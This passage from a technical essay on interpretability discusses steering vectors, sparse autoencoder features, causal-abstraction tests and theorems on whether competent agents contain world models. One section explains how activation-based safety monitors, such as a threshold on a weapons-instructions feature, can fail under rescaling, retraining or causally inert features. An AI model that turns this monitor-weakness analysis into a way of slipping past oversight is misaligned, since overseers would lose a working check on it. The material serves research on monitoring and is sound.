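The shape of the curve also depends on how researchers measure the effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the difference between two answers' scores before softmax, and defines steerability as the slope of a line fitted to that difference at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. If each step of steering adds 1 to the difference, starting from zero, the probability of the favoured answer rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and then 95%. So for the same model and texts, doubling the feature can double the effect on the score difference without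 doubling the effect on the probability.

### Features that are not amounts

Some features have no "more" or "less". Engels and co-workers found that language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, much like the digits. Neighbouring days are about 51° apart, and the angle gives the day, so doubling the length of Wednesday's vector doesn't change which day it represents or make it more Wednesday.

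A single direction can't capture such a feature. Along the Monday direction, Tuesday and Sunday both have a coordinate of 0.62, so that coordinate alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Sharkey and colleagues note that early versions of the linear representation hypothesis required features to be one-dimensional, and that later work refuted this. The hypothesis now allows features that occupy a plane or a larger space.

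Length can also represent something other than intensity. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes small recurrent networks that Csordás and co-workers trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, a vector's direction represents the symbol and its order of magnitude represents the symbol's position. If vectors for the first, second and third positions had lengths 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the vectors for a symbol in both the first and third positions would add up to a vector of length 1.01. A researcher who read that length as an intensity would wrongly conclude that the symbol was 1% stronger than usual.

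As of their paper, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model in which a variable that affects the output has a nonlinear code like this. (A circle counts as linear for this purpose, because a linear map can pick out its plane.)

### Features of the data and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from Apollo Research, raises a more general objection. It argues that looking for directions by decomposing a layer's activations alone is likely to find patterns in the activations that the model's computation doesn't use.

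Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, that lie on a complicated curve in all the data, but the network treats them as independent. Its activations still follow the curve because they are calculated from x and y, and an autoencoder may find features for different parts of the curve. These features describe the data correctly but have no role in the network.

In another example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder can describe each object with one active feature, such as "blue square", or with two, such as "blue" and "square". The sparsity penalty favours one feature over two, so the autoencoder learns the combinations. The preference can reverse when more objects are present at once. If all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes were present, describing them would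 take nine combination features but only six separate colour and shape features. In both cases, the autoencoder learns the sparser description, but the model may use the other.

Commenters on the essay replied that researchers can detect features the model ignores by changing a feature and checking whether the output responds. Some also thought that "blue square" would be useful to find even if the model handles colour and shape separately. The essay's defenders answered that anyone who uses the model's later computation to choose the features has accepted their point, since they object only to decomposing activations in isolation. The two sides therefore disagree less than the title suggests, because both accept that a pattern in the activations is not enough by itself.

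Experiments with untrained networks support the objection. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models, both on reconstruction and on how well a language model could explain them.

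A random network still turns the word "dog" into different activations from the word "tax", so a feature can respond to "dog" and get a correct explanation even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores for explanations don't guarantee that researchers have found features the model computes with, and they recommend routinely comparing results with those from random networks.

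### Meaning through intervention

Olah's comparison with a program also lets us define a variable's meaning by how the program uses it. Geiger and colleagues develop this into a theory in which an internal state represents a property only if the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can misrepresent the property.

Their example is a task with four symbols. The answer is "yes" if the two pairs match in being same or different. AABB gets a "yes" because both pairs are the same, and so does ABCD because both are different, but AABC gets a "no". A natural algorithm has two internal variables:

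$$B_1=(x_1=x_2)\qquad B_2=(x_3=x_4)\qquad \text{answer}=(B_1=B_2)$$

To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on AABB and replace the activations that supposedly hold B₁ with those from CDEE, whose first two letters differ. The answer should change from "yes" to "no". If such swaps always have the predicted effect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Researchers usually have to rotate the activations first, as in the distributed alignment search that Sasaki and colleagues used for comparing lengths.

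This kind of meaning doesn't depend on a scale. The activations for "same" and "different" could be 3 and −3 or 0.1 and 0.2, as long as the swaps work. Interventions therefore avoid the problem with the value of 8, at least for variables with a few separate states.

### Almost any algorithm in almost any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that this definition is too generous if researchers can use any reversible map instead of a rotation. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. Their proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, no layer loses information about the input, every layer can lead to every output, and the network has room for the algorithm's variables.

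The reason is roughly that if no two inputs produce the same activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activations, calculate the algorithm's variables and put each in its own coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map only has to produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The test therefore succeeds regardless of how the network computes its answers, because the map itself carries out the algorithm.

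Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, the swaps gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in language models with random weights. The swaps also worked in small trained models that had failed to learn the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The random networks couldn't do the task, so the maps must have learned it.

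Rotations were much less prone to false matches. In a model with 410 million weights, they reached near-perfect agreement only after full training. Nonlinear maps also had limits in practice. In a small network that solved the four-symbol task, they reached only about 50% agreement, no better than guessing, with an algorithm that copies the first symbol. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small.

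Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map lets someone control the network as the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such match explains the network, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. If a child who can compare shapes and faces also learns to distinguish up from down, the algorithm with B₁ and B₂ predicts that the child can do the task with arrows, while a map fitted to a fixed set of inputs makes no such prediction. They cite work by Huang and co-workers in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task.

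Sutter and colleagues also concede that their proof shows that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The dispute is then about how to restrict the maps. Restricting them to linear maps assumes something about how networks represent things, which is part of what researchers wanted to find out.

Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with one extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Nothing in the model uses this neuron. A separate direction in the model determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

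Suppose the first coordinate is the gender neuron, −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the second is the verb direction, where negative means "is" and positive means "are". "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), a difference of (6, 0). If a researcher swaps only the part along the diagonal between the two coordinates, this adds (3, 3) to the man's activations. They become (0, 2), and the verb changes to "are". The model has no rule that makes verbs plural for women, but the swap makes it look as if it does.

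The example also depends on the scale of the unused neuron, which is arbitrary because the model doesn't use that neuron. If the neuron were −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, the verb coordinate would only reach 0 and the verb might not change.

The 2026 paper reports such false features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. A high success rate in swaps is therefore necessary but not sufficient. This weakens the evidence that Sasaki and colleagues found for separate number and unit differences, although their comparison with other sets of variables is still some evidence. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't show where in the network each variable is.

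### Monitors, comparisons and audits

These problems make it harder to use activations to keep models safe. Suppose a company runs an autoencoder alongside its model and stops any conversation in which a feature for weapons instructions exceeds 8. If the company retrains either network, the same text may produce a value of 3 or 30. With the usual encoder, tokens with long activation vectors can also push the feature above 8, even though the next layer would process them like any others.

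The company could instead set the threshold at the value that only 1% of harmless conversations exceed. That percentage stays the same under any change of scale that preserves the order of the values. But the company has to measure it again for each new version, and it may not hold for a new kind of conversation. The threshold also gives no protection if the feature has no role in the model's computation. According to the Apollo Research essay, features without a clean causal connection to the model could mislead people who use them for monitoring.

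Comparing models is difficult for the same reason. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) describes steering a Gemma model and a Qwen model away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user too readily. Steering had its clearest effect in Gemma at a coefficient of 2000, while some conditions in Qwen broke down at 500. Gemma's activations might be longer, so these coefficients don't show that it is more resistant to steering. Dividing each coefficient by the typical length of the model's activations would correct for the difference in length.

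Dividing by length still wouldn't make two curves comparable if they have different shapes. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) uses pharmacology's distinction between potency (how small a dose works) and efficacy (how large the effect can get). The effects it measured were not proportional to the dose, so a single ratio can't describe both potency and efficacy. Suppose the effect of a dose α is 10α/(α + 5) in one model and 40α/(α + 20) in another. Both curves start with a slope of 2, but at α = 20 the effects are 8 and 20. Someone who compared only weak steering would wrongly conclude that the models respond alike.

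Two auditors may also get different features from the same model. Some models have a few huge activations, which can put up to 99.9% of the variation along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that each training run of an autoencoder rebuilds this direction from a different set of features. These features then appear to be the most important. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

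The same direction makes reconstruction look better than it is. One autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training and added it back afterwards. Two runs then shared between 73% and 99.5% of their top features, depending on the model, up from between 4% and 39.5%. This makes the list of features more repeatable, which an audit needs, but two runs could also agree on features of the data that the model doesn't use.

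A missing feature is also hard to interpret. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts have one. An auditor who used only autoencoders trained on general text could miss a concept the model has.

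## Whether competence requires meaningful internal quantities

An auditor who finds no feature for harmful requests in a model might still insist that it has one, because it couldn't refuse such requests without representing them somehow. The auditor is inferring what a system contains from what it can do. Similar arguments have a long history in philosophy and control theory, and some recent ones are theorems about AI agents.

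The universal approximation theorem shows that a network can be accurate while computing with numbers that don't represent anything. An argument that competence requires meaningful quantities therefore needs a premise beyond accuracy, such as a definition of computation or a requirement that the system handle many different tasks.

### Computation with and without meaning

The shortest argument is philosophical. Computation is the processing of representations, and a neural network computes, so its states must represent something. The first premise is the semantic account of computation, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor summed up as "no computation without representation".

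Any account of computation has to distinguish computers from other objects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* uses a rock to show why this is hard. A rock warming in the sun passes through four temperatures. If we label the first and third 0 and the other two 1, the rock has produced the sequence 0101, like a circuit that keeps flipping a bit. On the semantic account, the rock doesn't compute because its temperatures don't represent anything. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* defends a version of this account, on which laptops and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties, while stomachs and hurricanes don't compute because they lack them.

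The main argument for the account is that one device can carry out several computations at once. For example, suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. The gate computes "and" if a high voltage stands for 1, and "or" if it stands for 0. The physical process is the same either way, so what the voltages stand for seems to determine which computation the gate performs.

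Piccinini (2018), in *Physical Computation*, argues that a computer is a certain kind of mechanism, and that its states need not represent anything for it to compute. One could describe a logic gate by its voltages and let the user decide what they stand for. This mechanistic account requires the states to be independent of the medium that carries them. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects that on one reading of this requirement too many things count as computers, and on the other the brain's own computations can't count.

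This dispute matters little for neural networks, though. Even if the semantic account is right, the argument shows only that some of a network's states represent something, and those states might be just its inputs and outputs. The definition doesn't require any activation in between to represent a length, let alone to have a unit.

In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor defends what he calls the formality condition, that mental processes have access only to the formal, nonsemantic properties of representations. He therefore did not think that meaning drives the process. Similarly, a pocket calculator multiplies 3 by 4 through the same electrical steps whether the 12 is the area of a floor or the price of some cheese, though the 12 still means something to its user.

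A state can be meaningful even though only its form has effects. A layer in a network, for example, responds to the number 1.2 whether or not that number represents a length in metres. Meaning can still help explain why a network has its weights, if training kept the weights that made some activation track a length in the world. But that explanation depends on how the particular network developed, and the formality condition gives no reason to think that every accurate network developed that way.

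### The good regulator theorem

In control theory, Conant and Ashby (1970) argue in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that anyone who wants to control a system as well and as simply as possible must build a model of it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* counts more than 1,700 citations of their paper.

In their setting, a system is in some state, a regulator responds with an action, and the two together determine an outcome z. Regulation succeeds if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy,

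$$H(Z)=-\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)$$

which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose a heater can warm a room by 10 degrees:

| Room before | Heater on | Heater off |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, 10 °C | 20 °C | 10 °C |
| Mild, 20 °C | 30 °C | 20 °C |

If a regulator turns the heater on in a cold room and off in a mild one, the room always ends up at 20 °C, so the entropy of its final temperature is zero.

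According to the theorem, the simplest of the best regulators assigns one fixed action to each state. To prove this, suppose a regulator uses two actions in the same state and they lead to different outcomes. Shifting probability towards the more common outcome makes the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers the entropy, so this regulator wasn't among the best. In the best regulators, all the actions used in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and dropping all but one of them doesn't change the entropy.

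Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, from states to actions, a model of the system. This is a very weak sense of "model", because the rule can be a constant. If we replace the heater with a unit that brings the room to 20 °C from any temperature, the best regulator leaves it on all the time. Its behaviour contains no information about whether the room was cold, but it still counts as a model of the room under the theorem. The definition of success is just as weak, since a regulator that reliably kept the room at 50 °C would also achieve zero entropy. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth writes that Conant and Ashby's paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics. Conant and Ashby concede that some equally successful regulators are not models, and describe these as unnecessarily complex. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025)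 adds that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every good regulator. In this version, an observer can always interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as its sensors receive input. The theorem needs very few assumptions, but the beliefs depend partly on the observer, who chooses what counts as success, so a different observer could attribute different beliefs to the same system. The beliefs may also be trivial, since the unit that is always on could "believe" only that the room has some temperature.

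### Reading a model from an agent's choices

More recent theorems require the agent to succeed in many situations instead of one, which rules out most constant rules. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider agents that adapt to changes in their environment. For example, an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella, and scores 1 if it has one in the rain or leaves it at home in dry weather, and 0 otherwise. It should carry the umbrella if the probability of rain, p, is above ½. In a simulation, we can tell the agent that we will prevent any rain with probability q, which reduces the probability of rain to (1 − q)p. If the agent stops carrying the umbrella when q passes 0.375, then

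$$(1-0.375)\,p=0.5\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=0.8$$

Repeating the test while forcing clouds to be present or absent gives the probability of rain in each case, which shows whether clouds cause rain.

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent's decisions are enough to work out which variables influence its score and how those variables depend on each other. This holds for almost all decision problems in which the agent's choice doesn't affect the environment but the best choice depends on it. If the agent falls slightly short of the best expected score, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem has a demanding premise, since the agent must do well under every intervention the theorem covers and every random mixture of them. It also treats the ideal case where the agent knows which intervention has occurred.

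In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe and reach all of them, and that the transition probabilities don't change. They also require the agent to achieve at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible success rate on every goal with up to n steps.

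Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability P, which we don't know. We offer the robot a choice between two goals over ten pushes, with the door closed again after each one. Either the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. A good robot chooses "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. If P is 0.7, these are the chances of success near the point where it should switch:

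| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most r |

Anyone who sees the robot switch at r = 7 can calculate that P lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes and a switch at r = 70, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. This reasoning can also apply to an imperfect robot. At r = 7, the wrong choice succeeds only 62% as often as the best one, so a robot that always achieves at least 70% of the best possible success rate can't make the wrong choice there.

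In general, if $\hat P$ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.068. An agent that reaches only a tenth of the best success rate must still reveal this P to within about 0.02 if its goals have 10,001 steps. For a rare event with P = 0.001, however, δ = 0.1 and n = 101 give a bound of 0.0047, which is almost five times P, so the agent may know almost nothing about the event.

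The result fails for agents that care only about the next step. A robot of this kind trying to open a door has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover those probabilities from its choices. They also tested agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

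### A recoverable model without readable variables

The robot in the example could be just a table of eleven entries, with "more than r" for r from 0 to 6 and "at most r" for r from 7 to 10. The number 0.7 doesn't appear in the table, and no entry stands for the probability that the door opens. Someone who knows what the goals were can calculate that probability from where the entries change. Richens and colleagues likewise note that the theorem proves a model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses it for planning.

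A table for every possible goal would be enormous, so a network of limited size probably stores something more compact. That is a reason to look for variables inside it, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are there or that anyone could read them from a few activations.

The recovered model's numbers also lack most of what makes a number a quantity in the physical sense. Its probabilities are dimensionless, and its states are only labels. The proof would be the same if the robot's positions were recorded in feet instead of metres, or as arbitrary code words.

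Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, relaxes several assumptions at once. His agents may act at random, observe only part of their environment and do well only on average. He tests them with bets on whether an event will happen. If the probability of the more likely result is ½ + m, and the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, it loses a share of the best possible success rate equal to

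$$\delta=w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

Suppose a door opens with probability 0.8 if nobody locked it earlier and 0.2 if somebody did, and the door looks the same in both cases. Here m is 0.3, so the loss is 0.75w, where w is the probability of betting wrongly. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases must bet with the same probabilities in both, so its two values of w add up to 1 and its average loss is 0.375. Any agent with a lower average loss must have a memory that distinguishes the two cases. This result establishes a requirement on internal states, which the table of goals and actions did not.

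But this only requires the agent to make a distinction, not to record a value. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 call for the same bet, so an agent can always bet correctly without recording which one it faces. To make the value necessary, Nayebi must let the agent choose between the event and lotteries with various known odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no losses, an observer can recover the probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05.

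Nayebi also proves that two agents that do almost perfectly on the same tests, and store no more than the tests require, have the same memories up to an invertible recoding. One agent might store 1 for a locked door and 2 for an unlocked one, while the other stores 7.3 and −40. In Stevens's terms, these values form a nominal scale, which records only whether things are the same or different. The tests determine which distinctions the agent needs. The orbit network fits this pattern, since predicting a planet's position never required the planet's mass.

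### Two codes for the same data

Many networks only fit data and never have to choose between goals. For them, there are theorems pointing the other way. Consider pictures of rectangles whose widths and heights vary independently. Let a be the base-2 logarithm of the width divided by 1 m, and b the same for the height, and suppose that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A network could describe each picture by a and b, or by

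$$c=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\qquad d=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

where c depends only on the rectangle's area and d only on the ratio of its sides:

| Rectangle (width × height) | (a, b) | (c, d) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m × 1 m | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| 2 m × 2 m | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| 1 m × 4 m | (0, 2) | (1.41, −1.41) |

The numbers c and d are also independent and follow the same normal distribution as a and b. A network that generates pictures from random values of c and d therefore produces each rectangle exactly as often as one that uses a and b, so no amount of such data could show which code is right. The codes also differ in the dimensions of their quantities, since one describes two lengths and the other describes an area and a dimensionless ratio.

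Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this problem is general in nonlinear independent component analysis, which tries to recover independent hidden variables from unknown nonlinear mixtures of them. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a similar result for disentangled representations, in which each coordinate should correspond to one factor in the world. If the hidden variables aren't normally distributed, one can stretch the scale of each until it is, rotate them as above, and undo the stretching. Changing one of the old variables then changes all the new ones, so a code that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other, as Locatello explains in his thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021).

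Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods and found that well-disentangled models seemingly can't be identified without labels. Disentanglement didn't seem to reduce the number of examples needed to learn later tasks. This counts against a common argument that separate, meaningful variables must help a network learn, though only for the methods and tasks they tested.

The theorem shows that data alone do not force a network to use meaningful variables. Networks may still use them, because their architecture and training method favour some codes over others. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) makes this point and adds that assumptions about both the model and the data are needed for the code the model favours to be the true one.

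Several added assumptions can make the variables unique. One is that the data are weighted sums of the hidden variables, at most one of which is normally distributed. If a and b were spread evenly between −1 and 1, c could reach its maximum only when d is 0, so c and d would not be independent and we could reject them. Another is that conditions change in a known way. Suppose a second, labelled set of pictures has widths with twice the standard deviation. The covariance of c and d is half the difference between the variances of a and b. In the second set it is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so c and d are no longer independent, but a and b still are. When the mixing is nonlinear, the proofs usually need several such changes. Labels and pairs of pictures that differ in only one factor can also help.

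Even these assumptions determine the hidden variables only up to their order and scale in the linear case. In the nonlinear case, each variable can usually also be stretched by its own function. A network might therefore have a coordinate that varies only with width, but its values would still have no unit.

### Whether large models converge

Large models may settle on the same code in practice, even though nothing in the data forces them to. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways, so two things that are close together in one model tend to be close in the other. The paper proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that is right, competence might lead to meaningful representations even without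 a proof that it must.

Agreement about distances is weaker than agreement about variables, however. The two codes above give the same distance between any two rectangles, because one code is a rotated version of the other (with one axis reversed). For example, the rectangles of 4 m × 1 m and 2 m × 2 m are 1.41 apart in both. Two networks that used these codes would get a perfect similarity score, even though no coordinate in one means the same as any coordinate in the other. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), earlier work suggests that distances are usually consistent across networks while coordinates differ.

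Researchers also disagree about why the scores are high. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but reports no consensus on what the representations are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, based on a technical challenge in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), that some of the apparent alignment reflects chance correlations, which become more likely as models grow. It also argues that similarity can't establish what a representation is about without an account of how the system uses it.

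*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights using CKA, a score that is 1 when two models have the same pattern of similarities among their inputs. Trained models scored 0.612, lower than the 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. A high score therefore doesn't prove that two models have learned the same things about the world, just as good explanations of autoencoder features didn't prove that a network had learned anything. The comparison doesn't refute Huh and colleagues, since trained models could become more alike as they improve and still be less alike than random networks of similar design.

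The similarity between the trained models was also concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model determines its answer. It was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The study attributes the similarity to similar architectures and the shared statistics of language. If so, models may represent the same inputs as similar while computing their answers from different internal variables.
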